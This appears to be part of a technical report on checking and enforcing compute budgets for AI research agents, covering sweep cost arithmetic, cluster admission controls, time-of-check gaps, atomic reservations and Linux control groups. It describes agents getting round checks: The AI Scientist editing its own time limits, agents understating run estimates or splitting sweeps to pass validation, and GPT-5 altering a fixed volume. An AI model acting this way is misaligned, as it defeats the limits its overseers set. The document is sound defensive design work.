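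The validator then expands every sweep into its full list of runs. A sweep is an instruction to repeat an experiment with different settings. If the design varies *k* settings with *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ values, and repeats each combination with *s* seeds, the number of runs is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ × *s*

It is safer to compute *N* before writing out the list. Ten settings with ten values each make ten billion combinations, and listing them could exhaust the validator's own memory. If the list is short enough to write out, the validator can drop duplicates and give each run its own figures, since a run with a larger model may take several times as long as the others. When all the runs are alike, the totals are simple products:

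- GPU time = *N* × *g* × *t*, where each run uses *g* GPUs for *t* hours.
- Storage = *N* × *c* × *b*, where each run saves *c* files of *b* gigabytes.
- Peak memory = *p* × *m*, where *p* runs share the host at a time and each needs *m* gigabytes.
- Elapsed time = ⌈*N* ÷ *p*⌉ × *t*, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of batches.

Adding seeds raises GPU time and storage but leaves peak memory unchanged, because memory depends on how many runs share the host. The same sweep may fit in memory with four runs at a time but not with eight. Finally, the validator compares each total with its cap and returns a verdict.

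### A sweep that breaks two caps

Suppose a project allows each design 100 GPU-hours and 1 TB of storage. An agent proposes to train a small model with every combination of six learning rates, five batch sizes and four model widths, using ten seeds for each. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 1,200 runs. Each run takes an estimated 12 minutes (0.2 hours) on one GPU, so the design needs 240 GPU-hours. Each run also saves 20 checkpoints of 2 GB, or 40 GB in total, so the design needs 48 TB of storage. The validator refuses the design because it exceeds both limits.

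The table compares the original with two smaller versions.

| Settings | Seeds | Checkpoints per run | Runs | Storage | GPU-hours at 12 minutes | GPU-hours at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 5 × 4 | 10 | 20 | 1,200 | 48 TB | 240 | 600 |
| 6 × 5 × 4 | 4 | 1 | 480 | 960 GB | 96 | 240 |
| 6 × 5 × 2 | 3 | 1 | 180 | 360 GB | 36 | 90 |

Both smaller versions pass if the 12-minute estimate is right. The 480-run version keeps every combination of settings but would go over the cap if the runs averaged 13 minutes.

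The 180-run version is safe even if the estimate is wrong, as long as the scheduler stops every run at 30 minutes, because the runs can then use at most 180 × 0.5 = 90 GPU-hours. To give the 480-run version the same guarantee, the scheduler would have to stop each run at 12.5 minutes, which would kill any run even slightly slower than expected.

A sweep can use at most *N* × *g* × *L* × *a* GPU-hours, where *L* is the enforced time limit in hours and *a* is the number of attempts allowed per run. If the scheduler restarts each failed run once, the 180 runs could use 180 GPU-hours, so the design has to state the number of retries. Similarly, a disk quota of 5 GB per run would limit the 180 runs to 900 GB.

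The cuts make the experiment less informative. With three seeds instead of ten, the random error in each average is about 1.8 times as large (the square root of 10 ÷ 3). That may not matter if the differences between settings are large, but the validator can't check whether they are. It should leave the choice of cuts to the author, who may prefer to drop a learning rate and keep the seeds.

### A refusal the author can act on

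If the verdict is only "too large", an agent has to guess which number to change. A useful verdict includes the total, the cap and the largest amount that would fit. For the original sweep, it could show that 100 GPU-hours is enough for 500 runs of 12 minutes, and that 1 TB holds 500 checkpoints of 2 GB. The author can then see that saving 20 checkpoints per run leaves room for only 25 runs.

The verdict should also list both problems at once, or the agent will fix the GPU time and resubmit before learning about the storage. A script that a Slurm user posted in the mailing-list thread *SPANK plugin to access job info at submission stage* collects its error messages, such as one telling the user to name a service level with a particular option, and shows them all together before rejecting the job.

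Some agent systems already return validation errors to the model. *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary et al., 2026) describes a chemistry system in which a model chooses the next calculation and supplies its inputs. The software checks those inputs before it runs anything, including whether a molecule's electric charge is physically possible, and returns any errors for the model to correct.

### Checks that clusters already run

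Kubernetes and Slurm have long run checks like these on whatever their users submit. In Kubernetes, an admission controller is code that intercepts a request after the system has identified the sender and confirmed their permissions, but before it saves anything. According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission controllers run in two phases. Those that can change the request, for example by filling in missing values, run before those that can only accept or reject it, so the latter check the final version. If any controller in either phase rejects the request, Kubernetes refuses the whole request.

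Kubernetes' *Policies* describes two kinds of rule that limit size. A limit range sets a minimum and maximum for each object, such as a container. A resource quota caps the total for a namespace, a named section of the cluster that usually belongs to one team. On a cluster with 32 GiB of memory, an administrator might give one team 20 GiB and another 10 GiB, and keep 2 GiB in reserve. A quota can also cap GPUs, storage or the number of jobs. The cap on jobs protects the cluster from a badly configured timer that keeps creating new ones. If a request breaks a rule, Kubernetes returns an error that identifies the rule.

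A request may also leave out a figure that the rules need. Kubernetes may then reject it or fill in a default that the administrator has chosen. A default can cause Kubernetes to refuse a container that is within the maximum. In an example from the documentation, the maximum is one processor core per container and the default limit is half a core. If a user asks for 0.7 of a core and sets no limit, Kubernetes fills in the default limit and refuses the container because the request is higher than that limit.

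The documentation also warns administrators about overwriting values that a user set, because people get confused when the object they receive differs from the one they asked for. The harm could be greater with experiments, because if a validator quietly changed ten seeds to three, the author might publish a description of a ten-seed experiment when only three seeds ran.

Kubernetes receives requests from people and service accounts, which are identities for software, through the same interface and puts them through the same series of stages. Limit ranges and quotas belong to a namespace, so they apply to whoever creates something there. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* adds that administrators should restrict who can change or delete a quota. That restriction matters particularly for agents, because The AI Scientist readily edited the time limits it could access.

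Quotas of this kind would not have stopped the 1,200-run sweep. Kubernetes adds up only the requests of unfinished containers, so the quota caps what a team holds at one time. The agent could run the sweep on four GPUs at a time and stay within a four-GPU quota for all 60 hours. Only a check on the whole design, or a running total of past use, would show that the sweep needs 240 GPU-hours.

Slurm lets administrators write their own submission check as a short program. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* explains that Slurm's controller runs this program on every submission, including requests that arrive through Slurm's web interface, whichever command the user chose. An agent therefore can't avoid the check by switching commands. The program can log, change or reject a job, and can look up the cluster's partitions and reservations. It also receives the user's ID, so an administrator could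 apply the same rules to everyone or write exceptions for particular people.

Slurm also has built-in limits, but by default a job that breaks one may wait in the queue instead of failing. In *Job remains "PENDING" with reason "QOSMaxGRESPerUser"* (2025), an administrator described jobs that requested two or more GPUs where the rules did not permit it. The jobs stayed in the queue, and the only sign of trouble was a code in the queue listing. The suggested fix was the DenyOnLimit setting. In a support answer, SchedMD (2021) showed that Slurm queued a job that broke the rules of its service level, but refused the same job at submission when DenyOnLimit was set.

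Immediate refusal is more useful to an agent, which might otherwise keep checking on a job that will never start, or submit it again. The error text could still be better, since it reports a policy violation but lists the number of jobs, their size and their time limits only as possible reasons. A short code is more informative, but only to someone who knows what it means.

### One set of rules for people and agents

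A site often can't tell agents from people, which makes it hard to apply looser rules to people. An agent usually works under the researcher's own account, as on the University of Southern California's clusters, so the scheduler receives the same user ID either way. Many designs are also joint work, in which a person edits an agent's draft or an agent edits a person's. Any exemption for people would in practice cover every agent that uses a person's account.

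A single set of rules is also easier to maintain. When the storage cap changes, an administrator updates one number, and there is no separate copy for agents that could go out of date. The site can test the rules on designs that people have already run successfully, which should reveal false denials before any agent depends on the validator. Human users help find false denials after that, because a researcher whose reasonable experiment is refused will probably complain, while an agent may shrink the experiment and carry on without telling anyone.

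People submit oversized work too. Geoff (2022), in *Rate-limiting sbatch and srun*, asked other Slurm users how to slow down a flood of submissions that resembled a denial-of-service attack on the scheduler. They suggested capping the number of jobs each user can submit, or using a submission program that recognises and rejects the pattern, and either remedy could apply whether a person or an AI agent wrote the script.

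The same validator can enforce different caps for different teams and projects. In the Kubernetes example, one team's quota is twice the other's, but the same code enforces both. A site could similarly allow a new agent project 10 GPU-hours and an established one 1,000, based on what each project needs and has earned. A person working on the new project would have the same 10-GPU-hour cap.

The best argument for treating agents differently is that they can submit far more designs than people and keep revising until one passes. Some revisions are what a refusal is meant to produce, such as cutting a sweep from 1,200 runs to 180. But an agent could also change the estimate from 12 minutes per run to 4, which would bring the original sweep's estimated GPU time under the cap without changing the work. Or it could save one checkpoint per run and split the sweep into three designs of 400 runs.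 Each would need 80 GPU-hours and 800 GB, so all three would pass, although together they would exceed both caps.

A validator can't recognise a false estimate however low the cap is, so stricter rules for agents would not solve the problem. Making the figures binding helps more. If the estimate also becomes the enforced time limit, a job estimated at four minutes can run for only four minutes. A running total for each project catches a sweep that has been split into smaller jobs, and a cap on submissions limits floods of requests. All three measures work equally well against a person who does the same things.

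An agent may also pass validation by cutting something the experiment needs, such as the baseline for comparison with its new method. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that turns each idea into a contract stating the baseline, the permitted operations and the results the experiment must deliver. A validator with access to such a contract could refuse a sweep that fits the budget but omits the baseline comparison.

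These replies don't fully answer the objection. Unlike a tired reviewer, fixed rules give the same answer on the hundredth attempt as on the first, but submitting more designs exposes any gap in the rules sooner. Suppose a validator wrongly accepts one design in 200. A person who submits 100 designs a year would get a bad one through about every two years, while an agent that submits 100 a night would do so about every two nights.

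### Model-written designs in a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a validator of this kind when they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments sent as software instructions. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract instead of in living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that strict checks ran before any experiment, to prevent "paper experiments" that look plausible in writing but that the robots can't perform.

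In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that GPT-5 wrote each design as a JSON file describing one plate with 384 small wells. Ginkgo's staff had written the validation rules with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The rules covered the plate's layout, the placement of its controls, the number of repeats of each mixture, and the ingredients. The validator checked that the laboratory had each ingredient in stock and that the robots could dispense the requested volume.

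Much of the validation involved checking that a design fit the available resources. Each well was to hold 20 microlitres. The cell extract took 5, the DNA solution 2 and a standard buffer 2, which left 11 for everything GPT-5 varied. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the checks.

Over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates that GPT-5 designed, and the cost per gram of protein fell to 40% below the best published figure. The staff found basic design flaws in two of the plates, less than 1%.

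In the first case, GPT-5 tried to change the volume of the standard buffer so it could add more of other ingredients. The design totalled 20 microlitres on paper, but the real mixtures exceeded that. The team updated the rules to prevent the error from recurring. A design that can alter a fixed quantity can pass almost any check on the total, so a validator should take fixed quantities from the laboratory's records.

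In the second, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so every well ended up with only two kinds of sugar. The plate produced no protein, but it passed because the check established only that the robots could make it, not that the experiment was worth doing.

In the first three rounds, the team also had another language model critique the designs that had passed and rank them on merit. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without any scoring. The researchers reached no firm conclusion about whether the ranking helped.

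The low number of flaws is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the validator contributed. Smith and colleagues give it part of the credit, but they did not run a comparison without it. GPT-5's task was also narrow, since Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots and the model only filled in the contents of each plate. From the fourth round on, GPT-5 could also use the validation code to check its work before submitting.

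Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, the published version of the code, includes a "skip_validation" option. Such options are useful for short examples. On a shared system, the software that queues the work should run the validator itself, so that an author can't bypass validation by setting the option.

### Fixing the size in advance

A project can avoid most of this checking by making every experiment the same size. In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) gives an agent one GPU and the code for training a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model has improved, and repeats. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that an industry analyst named the approach "the Karpathy Loop" and identified three parts: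 one file the agent can modify, one measure it tries to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

With a fixed job size, there is no sweep to expand or estimate to get wrong. Karpathy also notes that equal training times make experiments directly comparable, even when the agent changes the size of the model. He mentions one drawback, which is that results from different hardware are not comparable because a faster GPU does more in five minutes.

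A fixed time limit also gives the agent a reason to avoid waste. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) uses similar rules. In one of its tests, each trial gets 10 minutes on eight GPUs, and the finished product can't exceed 16 MB. In another, agents that make their code faster can train on more text in the time saved, which improves their score.

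Even with a fixed training time, an agent in *autoresearch* can enlarge the model until it no longer fits in the GPU's memory, or save files until the disk is full. The five-minute limit is set in a file the agent is told not to change, but the training loop that enforces it is in the file the agent edits. A careless edit could remove the stopping rule, so the setup still needs an external limit.

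The bigger drawback of a small fixed size is that it rules out a lot of research. In *Athanor* (2026), where agents study how to improve language models after their initial training, a full evaluation took 26 minutes, and each agent's first complete training job took between 4.4 and 8.5 hours. The longest would fill 102 five-minute slots. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The median run lasted about 2.5 hours, and most of the GPU time went to large runs that tested whether earlier findings held at full scale. Short runs can suggest which ideas to pursue, but they can't replace these large runs.

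Another option is to fix the total budget and let the agent choose the size of each job. In *RSIGym*, each experiment has one budget, and the agent decides how much to spend on producing data, training models and evaluating them. The software checks the remaining budget before each operation, reports the cost to the agent and lets it look up its balance at any time. The agent can therefore choose one long run over several short ones. But a positive balance doesn't show that a planned sweep will fit, and an agent that doesn't work out the sweep's total cost first may run out of money halfway through.

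A project could also combine these approaches by letting agents run five-minute tests freely within a nightly total and requiring a design and an acceptance check for anything longer. Most experiments would then need no estimate, and the validator would check only the few that could use up the budget.

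## Why run the same check again before execution?

An accepted design may wait in a long queue, or behind a week's worth of experiments that an agent proposed in one evening, and the facts that justified accepting it can change in the meantime. Running the validator again at launch takes little time because it only reads a short file and does some arithmetic. Making sure that nothing changes between the second check and the launch is harder.

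### What can change while a design waits

An agent that can write to the folder holding its designs can edit a design after the validator accepts it, often for a good reason. Suppose the validator accepts the 180-run sweep from the earlier example, which uses three seeds. The agent then sees noisy results from another experiment and raises the number of seeds to ten. The file now describes 600 runs, which need an estimated 120 GPU-hours and 1.2 TB of storage, both over the project's caps. If the agent instead edited a script that the design calls, as when The AI Scientist changed its code to save a checkpoint at every update, the design would look the same at both checks.

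The host may also be busier. A job that needs 40 GB of memory fits on an idle 64 GB workstation, but not after a colleague has started a 30 GB job. Nothing is wrong with the design, so the job should wait. If the software refused it, the agent might shrink an experiment that would have fitted an hour later. But waiting rarely restores a low budget. In that case, the verdict should give the remaining balance so that the author can cut the design.

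Administrators sometimes change the rules, too. Ginkgo's staff updated their validator after GPT-5 altered a buffer volume that should have stayed fixed. After such a fix, a laboratory has to check the designs already in its queue against the new rules, or it may run experiments with the same flaw.

Some changes that invalidate an approval happen outside the computer. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes an agent approved to pay invoice 4711. If the company blocks the vendor before the payment goes out, the approval no longer counts, even though the payment request is unchanged. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the task's state, the plan's revision, the current policy and an expiry time, and a change in any of these cancels it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) also warns that an approval can be authentic but out of date. It lists what software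 should recheck just before an action takes effect, including whether anyone has withdrawn the agent's authority. An expiry time is the crudest of these safeguards, but it also limits the harm from changes that nobody thought to list.

### The gap between checking and acting

Computer-security researchers call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition, then acts on the result after the condition has changed. In a classic attack, a program with administrator rights checks that a user may write to a file, and the user swaps the file for a link to a protected one before the program opens it. The usual fix is to make the check and the action atomic, so nothing else can happen between them.

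*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problems in agents built on language models. Such an agent typically checks something in one tool call and acts on it in another. The model takes a second or two between the calls to read the result and choose its next step, and another program can change the conditions it checked during that time. This can cause failures even without an attacker. If two agents on one workstation each find 20 GB of free memory and each start a job that needs 15 GB, the host runs out of memory even though both agents checked.

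The researchers took tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test environment that simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged 56 of them open to the problem, because a later call relies on something that an earlier call read. They then tested three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
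- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% in the plans that GPT-4o produced.
- Fusing two risky tools into one, so that the model has no turn between them, cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to about five. The 12% looks low given that 55 plans were vulnerable, but it may include only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight.

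Combining the tools narrowed the gap between check and action far more than rewriting prompts reduced risky plans, and the same approach suits job launches. The software that starts a job should also run the check, as one operation, instead of leaving the agent to check and then launch. That operation has to be atomic, because a shorter gap makes a collision less likely but doesn't rule it out.

There is still little research on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found only one other paper on it. That paper covers browser agents, which may act on a page that has changed since they read it. Neither paper covers compute jobs, where days can pass between the check and execution.

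### Matching the accepted design to the one that runs

A cryptographic hash function can quickly detect an edited design. It turns a file of any length into a short string, called a digest. Changing one character gives a completely different digest, and a good function makes it impractical to find two files with the same digest. At acceptance, the validator computes the design's digest and stores it with the verdict. Just before launch, the software computes the digest of the design it is about to run. If the digests differ, the software treats the design as new and sends it back for an acceptance check.

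Harmless differences between JSON files, such as the order of the settings or a single extra space, would also change the digest, so the software has to convert each design to a standard form before hashing it. *Faramesh* (2026) applies this idea to agents' requests in general. In its example, an English sentence asking to deploy a payments service and two differently worded structured requests all produce the same digest, while any change in meaning produces a new one and requires a new decision.

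The conversion can introduce errors of its own. If it drops a field that matters, such as the number of seeds, the three-seed and ten-seed sweeps will have the same digest. A fixed format for designs makes this less likely, because the software only has to sort the fields, convert the units and fill in the defaults, rather than interpret English.

The digest should also cover the scripts and container image that the design refers to, because an agent could otherwise change a script without changing the design. The software should run a private copy saved at acceptance, since an agent with access to the original could still edit it between the hash and the launch. These measures still don't cover every input. For example, a script that downloads the latest version of a dataset will do more work if the dataset has grown.

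A matching digest shows only that the design is unchanged, so the software still has to check capacity and budget. The software can save some work by storing a digest of the rules too, which *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* also lists. If neither the design nor the rules have changed, the sweep's total is still correct and under the cap for a single design.

A matching digest also doesn't stop an accepted design from running twice. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a prototype in which a proof of permission works for only one plan. A separate gateway keeps a list of the one-time codes it has already accepted, so nobody can reuse a proof. The prototype does not yet tie the approved plan to what the program does when it runs. EffectMatch likewise makes each approval good for one execution, which a worker must claim before the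 first step that has any effect. If a worker retries, or a second worker tries to use the same approval, that execution has already been claimed.

One-use approvals would have limited the DN42 bill, because the agent would have needed a new approval each time it reapplied its template.

### Two designs, one budget

Suppose a project has 8 GPU-hours left and an agent submits two designs, A and B, that need 5 GPU-hours each. Both pass the acceptance check, because 5 is less than 8 and neither has used anything yet. Repeating the check at launch may not help. If the system deducts a job's GPU-hours only when it finishes, the balance stays at 8 while A runs. If B launches during that time, it passes too, and the project ends up 2 GPU-hours over budget.

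The remedy is to reserve A's share at the moment of launch:

| Event | Check only | Check and reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| A reaches the front of the queue | Balance is 8, so A starts | Balance is 8, so A starts and 5 are set aside |
| B reaches the front of the queue | Balance is still 8, so B starts | Only 3 are free, so B waits |
| Running jobs finish | 10 used, 2 over budget | 5 used, 3 left |

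If *B* is the budget, *S* the amount spent, *R* the amount reserved for running jobs and *r* the new request, a job may start only if

*S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B*

The software has to compare these numbers and add *r* to *R* in one indivisible step. If it does so in separate steps, two launches can both read the old value of *R* before either updates it, and the original problem returns. Databases can prevent this by locking the record, so the second launch has to wait until the first has updated it.

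The request *r* should be the most the job can use, which depends on its enforced time limit. Reserving an estimate of 5 GPU-hours for a job that can use 8 would still allow an overrun. When the job ends, the software releases what it didn't use. If A uses only 2.5 GPU-hours, 5.5 become free and B can start.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this kind of race with agents that delegate work to several child agents, which spent from a shared budget at the same time. Without a lock, the child agents overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent with any of three safer methods, including an ordinary counter with a proper lock. A four-line counter was enough when only one agent was running, so the failures came from simultaneous spending rather than bad arithmetic. With Khan's own tool, a library for the programming language Rust, code that copies a budget or spends the same share twice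 won't compile, so a programmer can't forget the protection.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning a budget between 2023 and 2026, from public reports on 21 software projects. The most expensive cost about $2,150. Of the 110 entries in his wider catalogue, which also includes missing features and feature requests, 11 involve delegation of this kind and 27 involve retry loops. He searched for failures, so these counts show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

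Reserving the maximum ties up budget that jobs may never use. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. In his example, a service running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents each would spend $500 but set aside $3,000. A method that learns from past calls reduced the median reservation to 2.11 times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly brought it close to the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. Even a large margin can be too small for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the cap on output doesn't cover.

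GPU jobs can tie up even more. At the French particle-physics centre, reserving the full time users requested would set aside about ten times what the median job needed. Shorter time limits would free more of the budget but would also kill more jobs before they finished.

A site also has to decide when to reserve budget. If it reserves at acceptance, the agent learns immediately that B doesn't fit and can cut it to 3 GPU-hours, but an accepted design that never runs blocks other work until its reservation expires. If the site reserves at launch, no budget sits idle, but the agent may learn days later that an accepted design can't start. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) reserves at the later point. An early check rejects any operation that can't fit but reserves nothing for those that can. The software makes the reservation in the same step that records that it is about to act, then checks permissions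 and other facts that can change again just before acting.

If the budget service crashes just after sending A to the cluster, it finds a reservation but no result when it restarts. If it releases the 5 GPU-hours while A is still running, B can start and the project may overspend. If it launches A again, the same experiment may run twice. Zhang's system therefore releases a reservation only when it can confirm that the job never started. Otherwise it marks the outcome as unknown, charges the full amount if it has no better measurement, and doesn't repeat the action automatically. This may overcharge a project for a job that failed in its first minute, but an administrator can correct the charge later.

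### Scientist World

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes a system that enforced compute budgets on a thousand projects without human review. The Princeton team used agents to turn 1,000 machine-learning papers into Scientist World, a collection of runnable research tasks. For each paper, the agents reproduced the main method and defined what would count as an improvement, so that other agents could try to beat the original result.

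The agents in Scientist World cannot launch jobs on the cluster. Each works in a container, where it can edit code, and ends its turn by writing a short request file called "action.yaml". The agent uses this file to specify whether it wants to submit a job or finish, how many GPUs the job needs, and whether the job is only a quick test. Software outside the agent's control reads the file and returns it for rewriting if the format is wrong.

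A service called Nexus then checks the request against the project's remaining GPU-hours, the number of GPUs it may hold at once, and the pools of machines it may use. Nexus also caps the processors, memory and time for each job. If the request passes, another service, Hive, queues the job and runs it on a suitable free machine. When the job ends, Nexus saves the logs in the agent's folder, releases the GPUs and deducts the job's GPU-hours from the project's budget. The agent then gets a new turn to read the results. Once the budget runs out, the agent can't submit more jobs and must finish with the results it already has.

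Nexus also interrupts long jobs at set intervals, saves the latest logs and has the agent choose whether to continue, cancel the job or try something else. This can save hours on a run with a wrong data path or a model that has stopped learning. If the agent doesn't respond in time, the job continues.

Each paper had a cap of 70 GPU-hours, and most needed far less:

| | Median paper | All 1,000 papers |
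|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 76 | 239,506 |
| GPU-hours | 0.4 | 2,286 |
| CPU-hours | 6 | 28,338 |

If every paper had reached its cap, the total would have been 70,000 GPU-hours. The agents used about 3% of that. The average job took about 34 seconds of GPU time, partly because many jobs needed no GPU. Some papers took much more than the median. Reproducing one about training transformers without a standard component took about 19 GPU-hours, which was still well under the cap.

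These low figures don't show how well the budget check worked, because Lu and colleagues chose papers partly because reproducing them took little compute, and told the agents to start with the smallest experiment that could support a paper's main claim. They do not report how many requests Nexus refused. The cap of 70 GPU-hours was also so loose that a typical agent could have wasted a hundred times what it needed before the cap stopped it. It protected the cluster from an extreme case. A tighter cap would have caught smaller mistakes but also stopped work on papers that needed more compute.

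Scientist World largely avoids the delay between acceptance and launch because an agent requests each job when it is ready to run it. The job may still wait in Hive's queue, but there is no week-old plan to go out of date. The system also saves each job in version control with the exact code it ran, so a later reader can match every result to a program. As in *RSIGym*, the drawback is that Nexus never receives a whole plan and cannot add up its jobs in advance, so an agent can run out of budget before its most important experiment.

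Lu and colleagues describe deducting a job's GPU-hours after it ends, but not reserving them when it starts. This matters little when an agent submits one job and waits for it, but jobs running at the same time could use more GPU-hours than the project has left. In the trials where agents tried to beat the papers' results, each agent had 30 GPU-hours and could hold two GPUs at once. If one GPU-hour were left and two single-GPU jobs started with four-hour limits, they could use 8 GPU-hours, 7 more than remained. The cap on simultaneous GPUs and the time limits keep such an overrun small, but only reserving GPU-hours in advance would prevent it.

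The charges also differ from actual machine use. If a machine failure interrupts a job, Hive restarts it from the beginning and Nexus doesn't charge for the lost attempt. The charge for an hour is the same on a newer GPU as on an older one, so an agent that happens to get faster hardware can do more with its budget. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation.

### ScienceFlow

Nexus applies fixed limits to each project. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes a research system that also accounts for how busy the machine is and how useful a job is likely to be. Agents called research workers propose jobs, and a separate controller decides whether, where and for how long each one runs.

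A request gives the command, the type and number of devices, the expected run time, the memory needed and any hints about the job's research value. The controller adds its own estimates and compares the request with the free processors and GPUs, the storage, the queue and the remaining budget. It then chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Run now:** the job starts as soon as the controller has secured the devices.
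- **Observe, then run:** the job starts, but with an early review because its resource needs are uncertain.
- **Pending:** the job waits in the queue without holding a device.
- **Replan:** the controller returns the reason for the refusal, and the worker revises its plan.

Before a job starts, the controller takes out a lease on each GPU, a temporary right to use it. It acquires the lease atomically, so two jobs can't both claim the last free GPU, and releases it when the job ends or no longer needs the device. Some leases let jobs share a GPU under the controller's supervision. A lease protects the device while the job holds it, but doesn't reserve any of the project's total budget.

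When forecasts are poor, it makes sense to start a job under observation, since a few minutes of running can reveal more than any estimate. But the job can run out of memory in the first seconds, before any review, so it needs an enforced memory limit from the start.

If the controller's ordinary checks don't give a confident answer, it passes the request to a separate language model, which picks an outcome based on the request, its claimed research value and the check results. This may help with judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a job is worth delaying two others. But a model may answer the same request differently on different days. Part of its information also comes from the agent requesting the job, so an agent that describes every job as vital could gain an advantage.

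Zhang's system gives its model less authority. The model's findings can block an automatic approval or send a request to a person, but they can't permit anything the fixed rules don't allow. A site could combine the two approaches by using ordinary code to reject any job over budget and a model only to decide which of the remaining jobs should go first.

The controller keeps reviewing jobs after they start. It checks whether the process is alive, how much of the GPU it is using, whether its results are improving and whether it has saved anything useful. From this it estimates when the job will next produce a useful result and whether the budget will last until then. If the evidence is unclear, it asks the worker for advice but makes the final decision itself. It can let the job continue, give it a fixed period to show measurable progress, or stop it and ask for a new plan. Before stopping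 a job, it saves any work the agent can reuse.

In one 24-hour run, two workers shared one GPU while trying to tell icebergs from ships in radar images. The controller stopped a job that was keeping the processor busy but using none of the GPU. When another heavy job couldn't proceed, the system ran a lighter one instead, which produced a valid answer in under 14 seconds.

In records from 54 tasks, the controller's safeguards triggered 202 stops, and the controller stopped jobs it considered low-value early 157 times. The paper doesn't establish how many of those jobs would have succeeded if left alone, so these counts don't measure how often the controller was right. GPU use averaged only 27.5% across the recorded samples, which suggests that much of the system's capacity was still idle.

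The developers tested this control on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past data-science competitions. A run succeeds if its result would have earned at least a bronze medal in the original contest. With three runs per task and 24 hours for each, the full system won medals in 53 of 66 runs (80.30%), compared with 46 (69.70%) when the developers removed execution control. Three of the seven extra medals came from one leaf-classification task, in which the full system succeeded in all three runs and the system without execution control in none.

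A difference of seven runs is modest, but the results on longer tasks also favor execution control. In a competition to detect eye disease, the median time to a first medal was 5.18 hours with execution control and 8.05 hours without it. The version without it had reached its final success rate by the halfway point, while the full system went on to win more medals.

The test measured research output rather than safety, so a controller could raise the number of medals by stopping unpromising jobs early, even if no job ever put the host at risk. The developers also removed admission, leases and the review of running jobs together, so the result can't show how much the check before launch contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to remove only that check and count how many more jobs exhausted a machine or overspent a budget.

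## What stops a job that has passed both checks?

A job whose design contains a wrong estimate can pass the same check twice. A runtime limit can still stop it, because the limit applies to the job's measured resource use.

### Control groups

On Linux, most runtime limits rely on control groups. The kernel keeps processes in a tree of groups, and any process a job starts joins the job's group, so one limit covers the whole job. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, nothing in a subgroup can escape the restrictions on its parent group. But every limit defaults to "max", which means no limit.

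Two settings, memory.high and memory.max, control a group's memory. When a group goes over memory.high, the kernel slows its processes and tries hard to reclaim their memory. It never kills a process for crossing this limit, and in extreme cases the group's memory use can keep rising. When a group reaches memory.max and the kernel can't free enough memory, the out-of-memory killer ends a process inside the group. It can't end one outside the group, such as someone else's database, because a test suite inside it grew too large.

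The memory.high and memory.max settings work best together. memory.high gives monitoring software, such as ScienceFlow's controller, time to grant more memory or stop the job, and memory.max caps the memory of a job that keeps growing. The manual for systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, recommends memory.high as the main control and memory.max as the last line of defence.

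Swap, the disk space the kernel uses as overflow for memory, needs a separate limit called memory.swap.max. Without it, a job at its memory limit can spill into swap and slow everything else that uses the disk. Another setting, memory.oom.group, makes the kernel kill every process in the group or none, so an out-of-memory kill doesn't leave part of a job running.

The cpu.max setting limits how much processor time a group may use in each period, normally 100 milliseconds. A limit of 12 cores allows 1.2 seconds of processor time per period. A job with 16 busy threads on a 16-core machine uses that up in 75 milliseconds. The kernel then pauses the threads for the remaining 25, which slows the job but doesn't make it fail.

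A less strict setting, cpu.weight, takes effect only when groups compete for processor time. If a job has a weight of 20 and a colleague's programs have the default of 100, the job gets a sixth of the processor time while both are busy and can use all of it when the colleague's programs are idle.

The pids.max setting limits how many processes a group can run. It guards against fork bombs, which are programs that keep launching copies of themselves. A fork bomb will probably run out of process IDs before it reaches a memory limit. Once a group reaches its process limit, any attempt to start another process fails with an error. Threads count too, so the limit has to leave room for ordinary programs that use many of them.

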